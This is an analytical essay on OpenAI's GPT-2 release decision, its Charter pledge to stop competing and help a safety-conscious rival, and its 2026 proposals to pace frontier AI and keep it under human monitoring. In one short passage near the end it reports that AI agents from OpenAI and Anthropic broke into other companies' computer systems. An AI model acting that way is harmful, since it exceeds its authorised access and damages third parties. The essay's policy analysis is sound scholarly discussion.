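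Messages that Heath found in the court records show that other leaders thought similarly. Sutskever complained in 2022 that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and was not going far enough "to really hurt stability". In 2016 he had expected safety to require less openness, but now he wanted more openness in order to hurt a competitor. Mira Murati, another senior executive, favoured making the technology as widely available as possible, in part to keep OpenAI's lead and reduce competition, but she objected to rushing out a release within weeks no matter what, just because Stability was about to publish something similar.

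OpenAI did not carry out the plan at the time. It released gpt-oss almost three years later. The email shows how its chief executive argued for openness when he wanted it, but not why OpenAI had closed its research. The trial did not settle that question either. Musk claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its non-profit mission, and the jury found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

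### Altman's verdict on GPT-2

In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) recalled that OpenAI had been nervous about releasing GPT-2's weights because it was unsure how they would affect society. He wrote that this was, in retrospect, obviously "a misplaced worry", but that it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. He called this one of the most important things the company had figured out.

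This partly vindicates the sceptics of 2019. Many had said that GPT-2 was not dangerous, and OpenAI's chief executive now agreed, though he did not agree that the danger had been a pretext. He described real nervousness, as had the employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron, but a chief executive is unlikely to admit that his company had faked its concern.

Hindsight also makes caution look worse than it was. Suppose a laboratory delays ten models, each of which has a one-in-ten chance of doing serious harm. About nine of the delays will look unnecessary afterwards, but the laboratory may still have been right to delay all ten. To show that OpenAI had made a mistake, a critic would need to argue that the risk was negligible given what anyone knew in February 2019. Some language researchers did argue this, but most of them had been unable to test the full model. Jack Clark's later comparison with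 a badly timed market bet seems more careful than Altman's word "misplaced".

The precedent argument survives Altman's verdict easily, because Shlegeris had never relied on GPT-2 being dangerous. A harmless model is good enough for practice.

But Altman drew a different lesson from the practice. Iterative deployment gives people each new model fairly quickly, whereas a staged release makes them wait for a finished one. One advantage over the 2019 approach is that OpenAI can correct or withdraw its main models because it runs them on its own computers, whereas it could never take back GPT-2. However, the public encounters many of the problems first, and relying on corrections after release doesn't address Soares's objection about a system strong enough to defeat its makers.

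Iterative deployment also suits a company that sells its models, because each release brings in customers. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* noted that Altman spoke of giving people access to AI, not of having many companies provide it, so OpenAI could remain central while presenting itself as decentralising. Defenders of the GPT-2 decision had hoped it would start a habit of waiting before release, but OpenAI said the episode had taught it how to keep releasing models.

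The restrictions on Astra five months later came closer to what Shlegeris had wanted. OpenAI withheld abilities it considered dangerous under a written framework with defined levels of risk, which it had lacked in 2019. It is hard to tell how much GPT-2 influenced this, since a company whose model could help people break into computers would have had plenty of reasons for caution without a precedent. OpenAI also released the rest of Astra, so it has yet to show that it would again keep a finished flagship model from the public for nine months, as it did with GPT-2.

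## What became of the pledge to stop competing

The stop-and-assist pledge was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, eight years after the Charter appeared. Its wording is so open to interpretation that people had by then used it both to defend OpenAI and to argue that the company should give up the race for AGI.

### How the pledge would work

The pledge applies only to a rival that is value-aligned, safety-conscious, close to building AGI and likely to build it before OpenAI does. OpenAI defined neither "value-aligned" nor "safety-conscious". It gave a number only for closeness, and tentatively, writing that a typical condition "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It left the terms to later agreements, and OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival met the conditions.

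The number is also ambiguous, because "success" could mean building AGI at all within two years or building it first. On the first reading, two equally close laboratories could each have a 70 per cent chance, and if both had made the pledge, each might have to stop and help the other. The Charter's words "before we do" favour the second reading, which avoids this absurdity but has a worse problem.

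Suppose two laboratories have made the pledge, and each puts its own chance of building AGI first, within two years, at 60 per cent and the other's at 40 per cent. Neither thinks its rival has a better than even chance, so neither stops competing. They can't both be right, but neither has to be dishonest or even very wrong. If the true chances are 50 per cent each, both have overrated themselves by ten points, which is a modest error for people who have staked their careers on their own methods. If they shared their estimates and took the average, they would still not stop competing, because each laboratory's chance would be 50 per cent, which is not better than even.

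Perfect judgement would not help either. If n laboratories are equally close to AGI, and P is the chance that any of them builds it within two years, each has a chance of P/n of being first. The pledge applies only if

P/n > 1/2

Two or more equally matched laboratories cannot each have a better-than-even chance of building AGI first, because their chances cannot add up to more than 1. If one of three equal laboratories is certain to produce AGI within two years, each has a 33 per cent chance of being first, and all three keep racing. The trigger therefore works best when one project is far ahead, but in Bostrom's example a leader with a long lead already has time to finish its safety work. The Charter's loose wording would let OpenAI step aside at lower odds, but doesn't oblige it to.

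A promise about the end of a race can slow the race earlier, but only if rivals believe it. Imagine that the leading laboratory has a system almost ready. It can switch the system on now, with a 20 per cent risk of disaster, or finish its safety work first. If it waits and OpenAI steps aside, assume that the risk disappears. If it waits and OpenAI overtakes it, the leader puts the risk at 50 per cent, because it trusts OpenAI's safety work less than its own. Let q be the chance, in the leader's opinion, that OpenAI keeps its word. Waiting is safer if

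(1 − q) × 50% < 20%

so q has to be above 60 per cent. A leader who gives OpenAI only even odds of keeping the pledge will switch its system on, even if OpenAI meant every word. An insincere pledge that the leader believed would have done more good, at least until the leader found out.

Rivals have little evidence for estimating q. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (2024), an article about the limits of Musk's lawsuit, argued that a board's character is "hardly legible from the outside". It called for AI laboratories to create mechanisms that put outside pressure on their present and future directors, and to be as open as public companies about their ownership, executive pay and major contracts. The Charter put off the details of the pledge, but OpenAI could have signed an agreement in advance with a named rival or asked an independent panel to estimate the odds.

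### From a defence of OpenAI to a demand on it

In 2022 Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI, wrote a LessWrong post about common misconceptions of the company. One was that OpenAI was unaware of the risks of race dynamics, and Hilton answered it by quoting the pledge. The pledge is good evidence of awareness, since OpenAI could hardly have written it without understanding the danger. But Hoffman and Alexander had objected to what OpenAI did, and had never accused it of ignorance.

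Several of Hilton's readers made the same complaint. One thought that three of his five misconceptions were positions almost nobody held, so he only appeared to be engaging with criticism. Another parodied the post as a defence of the tobacco company Philip Morris. The reader who dealt most directly with the pledge called stopping at the last minute "a lot better than nothing", but was confused that OpenAI's understanding of races did not affect its other decisions. This reader also asked how OpenAI would know that the odds of success had passed one half, and whether it now regretted telling the world that GPT-3 worked.

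Another reader compared OpenAI's safety measures in general to a school that plans to make its pupils jump off a skyscraper and reassures them that everyone will wear a hard hat. The reassurance is alarming because it shows that the administrators have considered the danger and settled on a useless precaution. The reader admitted that the comparison overstated how obvious the risk was. But it fits the pledge fairly well if the danger comes from years of racing and the pledge covers only the last two years.

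A better-informed critic, who had worked at OpenAI, believed that it had meaningfully sped up AI without adequately considering the downsides. Safety-minded staff had objected to various decisions that accelerated the field, and the critic connected these disputes to many of the departures. If this is right, some people inside OpenAI shared the worry behind the pledge but lost the important arguments in the meantime.

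One reader also raised the older complaint about openness, arguing that a Manhattan Project scientist who feared that Hitler would get the bomb first would not have sent centrifuge designs to Germany, yet OpenAI kept publishing its blueprints. The reader had a point, given how much the GPT-3 paper revealed.

Hilton thought the disagreement was mostly about predictions. By his account, OpenAI's leaders considered gradual progress more likely than their critics did, were more optimistic about solving alignment, and worried more about bad actors. These beliefs make a promise that takes effect late look more reasonable. If AI improves gradually, OpenAI should have time to notice that a rival is ahead and negotiate terms, but if it improves suddenly, as Alexander feared in 2015, there may be no two-year warning.

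Three years later Hilton signed Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter that treated the pledge as something OpenAI might try to escape. In December 2024 OpenAI had announced that a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose, would take control of its business from the non-profit. The letter asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to prevent this. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed it, along with ten people who had worked at OpenAI, including Ryan Lowe, who had defended the company over GPT-2 in 2019.

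The letter listed the pledge among six safeguards that the plan put at risk, and noted that OpenAI had not said whether the new company would honour it. It asked the attorneys general to insist that OpenAI keep the pledge and to find out whether the company would recommit to it. It also wanted them to ask whether OpenAI considered its leading competitors not to be mission-aligned, and whether it believed humanity would be in danger if one of them built AGI first. The answers would have been useful because OpenAI would have had to either admit that it had rivals it might one day have to help or explain why it considered them not to be mission-aligned.

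The letter also used the pledge against an argument for racing. OpenAI had told the American government that American AI must prevail over Chinese AI. The signatories replied that OpenAI could serve that goal by giving its computers, staff and intellectual property to another American company or to the government. Their reply shows that America could prevail without OpenAI winning, though it goes a little further than the Charter, which requires the other project to be ahead.

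Altman had invited people to use the Charter in this way. According to the letter, he said in 2018 that OpenAI had made it public "so the public would hold us accountable".

### What legal force it has

Until October 2025 the Charter had some legal force. When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, it said that all investors and employees signed agreements putting the company's obligation to the Charter first, even if this cost them some or all of their financial stake. The company's operating agreement similarly gave the duty to the mission and the Charter's principles "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", as quoted in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025), an investigation by a freelance journalist.

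An ordinary company could hardly have kept the pledge without a rule like this, because its investors would have objected to helping a competitor win. But the rule did not make the Charter more precise. If the board had decided in good faith that Anthropic was not value-aligned, it could have kept competing and still fully complied with the Charter.

In May 2025, after the letter and other public opposition, OpenAI gave up its plan to end non-profit control. That October the two attorneys general let it restructure, subject to conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out California's conditions. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors.

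The pledge survived, according to a table in Not for Private Gain's *November update*, which lists it as lost by default under the abandoned plan and retained under the final one, "along with rest of the OpenAI Charter". Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had signed the April letter, said in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025), that the attorneys general referred to the Charter in their requirements and that the new company was to publish it. This was more than he had expected. He also said that someone in the Delaware attorney general's office had told the press that keeping the Charter was an important concession.

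The podcast's introduction called the pledge "binding". In the interview, its host, Rob Wiblin, said more cautiously that OpenAI was "kind of required" to follow it. His caution seems right. Whitmer regretted that the Charter was missing from the new company's certificate of incorporation, a public document that is difficult to change. The certificate puts the mission ahead of profit only on questions of safety and security. On other questions, directors have to balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, an article by a scholar of non-profit accountability, notes that the board of a public benefit corporation decides for itself how to weigh these interests and what harms to report.

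Enforcing the pledge depends largely on whether stepping aside for a rival counts as a safety question. The Charter lists the pledge under long-term safety, which suggests that it does. The Foundation acts on safety questions through a four-member Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. That power could help enforce the promise to stop competing. It is much less clear that the committee could order the company to lend its researchers and computers to a competitor, as the promise to assist the rival would require.

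Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology complicate even the promise to stop competing. Microsoft was once supposed to lose those rights when OpenAI achieved AGI. According to Whitmer, the new terms let it keep them until 2032 and sell AGI independently. Willison noted on 27 April 2026 that the clause ending Microsoft's rights at AGI appeared to be gone. If OpenAI stopped competing, Microsoft might continue to compete using the technology OpenAI had already built.

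The attorneys general could sue if OpenAI broke its agreements with them, but they would have to show that a rival had met conditions OpenAI never defined. Shareholders with at least 2 per cent of the company could also sue over its safety mission, though few investors would go to court to make their company help a competitor. When *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* appeared, legal scholars knew of no case in which a court had held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for neglecting its mission.

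Most of the people who would apply the pledge also have divided duties. The Delaware Department of Justice required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The second, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI by 2021, joined on 9 September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment, pointed out that this was about six weeks before the deadline and that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards. If OpenAI had to decide whether to help a rival, those nine would also owe duties to the company that stood to lose by it.

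### The April 2026 principles

Altman's *Our principles*, the April 2026 statement in which he called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, does not contain the pledge. He published it on a separate page from the Charter, and OpenAI still had the full Charter, including the pledge, on its website on 24 June. Some reports compared the two documents and wrongly concluded that OpenAI had deleted the pledge. Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026) said that the clause was gone, and Beeble wrote of its death.

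The reports were right that OpenAI's emphasis had changed. On 3 June, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that five core principles guide its work, referring to Altman's. Altman had promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change, but he did not explain how the new principles relate to the Charter. Readers had to compare the documents themselves to work out whether the pledge still applied.

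The first principle, democratization, is to resist the concentration of power and have decisions about AI made democratically, not by laboratories alone. The second, empowerment, is to give users broad freedom, with more caution where the effects are uncertain. Under the third, universal prosperity, Altman defended buying huge amounts of computing power and building data centres around the world, arguing that cheap AI would make everyone better off. The fourth, resilience, is to work with governments and other companies on dangers such as engineered diseases and cyberattacks. The last, adaptability, allows OpenAI to revise its positions, for example by giving users less freedom when society needs more protection.

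In the introduction, Altman stated a goal that the Charter had avoided, which was to put truly general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". He and Musk had promised something close to this in 2015, and Soares had objected to a similar sentence about access in 2023. The statement about data centres would hardly reassure someone worried about racing either, since a company that builds as much computing capacity as it can is preparing to go faster.

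The closest statement to the pledge comes under resilience, where Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is better than the pledge in one respect, because it could apply when OpenAI is in the lead.

The statement in the principles is weaker in other ways. OpenAI committed in the Charter to stop competing and gave at least a rough trigger, but in the principles it only expects to collaborate at some point, with no trigger and no mention of ceasing to compete with anyone. OpenAI had also used "expect" in the Charter when it forecast that it would publish less. It did eventually act on that forecast, so a stated expectation is some evidence of what it will do, but OpenAI alone decided when and why.

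### Whether Anthropic has already met the conditions

One blogger argued in 2026, in *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, that the time to keep the pledge had come. According to daily.dev's summary, the blogger noted that Altman's forecasts had shifted to put AGI roughly two years away and that OpenAI's best GPT models trailed Anthropic's and Google's on public leaderboards. The Charter's trigger also specifies two years, so the blogger concluded that OpenAI technically met its own condition and should stop competing. The blogger used this to show how far economic incentives had pulled OpenAI from its founding ideals.

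Anthropic is the more natural candidate of the two, given its founders' background in safety. According to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for laws that require risk assessments and independent testing. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to deny that Anthropic is safety-conscious in the ordinary sense.

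But Anthropic has had failures too. MyJoyOnline reported that both it and OpenAI had disclosed cases in which their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked other companies' computers. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. Without knowing this, OpenAI can't tell whether they meet the pledge's conditions. It could ask them, or let a trusted outsider compare their practices, but the Charter does not require it to find out.

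Value alignment is even more open to dispute, because the Charter does not specify which values count. Anthropic's stated concern for safety may be enough for many AI-risk critics, but OpenAI could still object to Anthropic's views on who should have access to AI or how much freedom users should get.

The weakest part of the blogger's argument is the odds. A forecast that AGI is about two years away doesn't identify who will build it. If the forecast means there is about a 50 per cent chance that anyone builds AGI within two years, Anthropic's own chance must be lower unless it has no serious competitors. Even if AGI were 80 per cent likely within two years, Anthropic would need more than five-eighths of that probability to exceed 50 per cent. The leaderboards put two companies ahead of OpenAI, which makes it less likely that either has such a large share.

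A leaderboard is also a poor guide to who will build AGI first. It compares released models on tests that cover far less than the Charter's definition of AGI. A laboratory can trail on those tests and still have more computing power or a better unreleased model. The rankings change quickly too. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called its most powerful product ever.

On this evidence, the conditions were not clearly met. But the blogger found a real weakness in the pledge, because OpenAI has never had to show that the conditions were not met. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI rates Anthropic's chances or what it thinks of Anthropic's values. A company that took the pledge seriously could publish both assessments every year, along with what would change its mind.

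### Slowing down together

OpenAI's leaders spent the autumn of 2026 discussing a different way to avoid a race, which was for everyone to slow down. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had already suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year, with a new international organisation to back the agreement.

In September 2026, a few days after the release of Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for "extreme caution". He was concerned that nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising so quickly. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to staff about a voluntary pause that OpenAI might coordinate with rival laboratories. Amodei then published an essay, "We Must Pace the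 Frontier", and Altman said he agreed.

Altman soon clarified that "we do not mean 'stopping'", in a statement quoted in Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. Progress would remain rapid, but companies would move more slowly than they could. OpenAI now wrote a safety case, an explicit argument that a step is safe enough to take, before any large training run that it expected to make a model much more capable. Altman did not think companies had to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law before they began. He also wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure could justify recklessness.

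That month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and it later said that the pause had hurt its competitive position. Altman told the United Nations Security Council that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would remain under human control. In early November, he added that this requirement should ultimately constrain progress, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAI's Sam Altman*.

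The most detailed proposal came on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman wrote with Brockman. They wanted to limit how intelligent AI can become relative to people, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also wanted developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether humans can still monitor what a model is doing. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* connects this proposal to a second essay by Pachocki, from 22 November, that called for shared measures of progress.

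OpenAI suggested perplexity as one of those measures and promised to publish its own progress on it. Leahy had learned from this score how weak his copy of GPT-2 was. Laboratories can compare their perplexity scores if they all test on the same text, but the scores measure only how well a model predicts text. Further training by trial and error can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it a better predictor, so a limit based on perplexity alone would miss some dangerous improvements. OpenAI proposed to use it alongside other tests.

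Bostrom's example helps to compare this approach with the pledge. The leader needs eight months to finish its safety work, and its nearest rival is three months behind. If the rival works at half speed, it catches up after six months, two months too soon. At a third of its normal speed, it needs nine months, and the leader has time to finish. So pacing can work without anyone leaving the race, but the leader gains time only if its followers slow down. A rival that honoured the stop-and-assist pledge would stop completely and help the leader with the eight months of work.

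The pledge requires more of OpenAI than pacing does, but only when OpenAI is behind a rival it approves of. Pacing can apply whoever is ahead and doesn't require OpenAI to decide that a competitor deserves to win, but it does require competitors to cooperate. In a passage quoted by Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, OpenAI argued that shared standards are essential to keep cautious developers from falling behind, a disadvantage it had promised in the pledge to accept alone.

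The pledge and the November statement also differ on how the race should end. Under the pledge, OpenAI would leave the field and strengthen the leader. In the November statement, OpenAI wrote that it wanted a competitive industry in which many companies succeed, and it rejected a race with a single winner. OpenAI could reconcile the two by saying that it wants competition now and would step aside only at the end. But a board guided by the November statement would have a reason to keep competing with Anthropic even after Anthropic had met every condition in the Charter.

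Some of what OpenAI now says is close to what AI-risk critics told it years earlier. Altman now shares Soares's concern that capabilities could outrun alignment, and OpenAI warns that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The proposed thresholds resemble the definite triggers Alexander asked for, but they aren't definite yet, since Altman describes the limits as a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

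Critics have viewed the pledge more favorably than OpenAI's recent conduct. Soares and Alexander both praised it in 2023, and Wiblin considered it a remarkable commitment for any company. *OpenAI Report Card* was much harsher about the company's first year under its new structure, concluding that it had never been realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit. It also suspected that Christiano's appointment was a publicity move during an uproar over safety. *The Tribune* noted the Washington Post's point that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models while calling for a slower pace.

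Altman partly agreed with those who found the industry's record poor. In an interview reported in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, he said it would be "very bad" if AI companies treated the next four years like the last four. In the same interview, Brockman said OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security. Together with the September pause on training, this is better evidence than the pledge that OpenAI will make sacrifices for safety. But OpenAI took these steps after its own agents had broken into another company's systems, and a rival's lead has yet to make it slow down.
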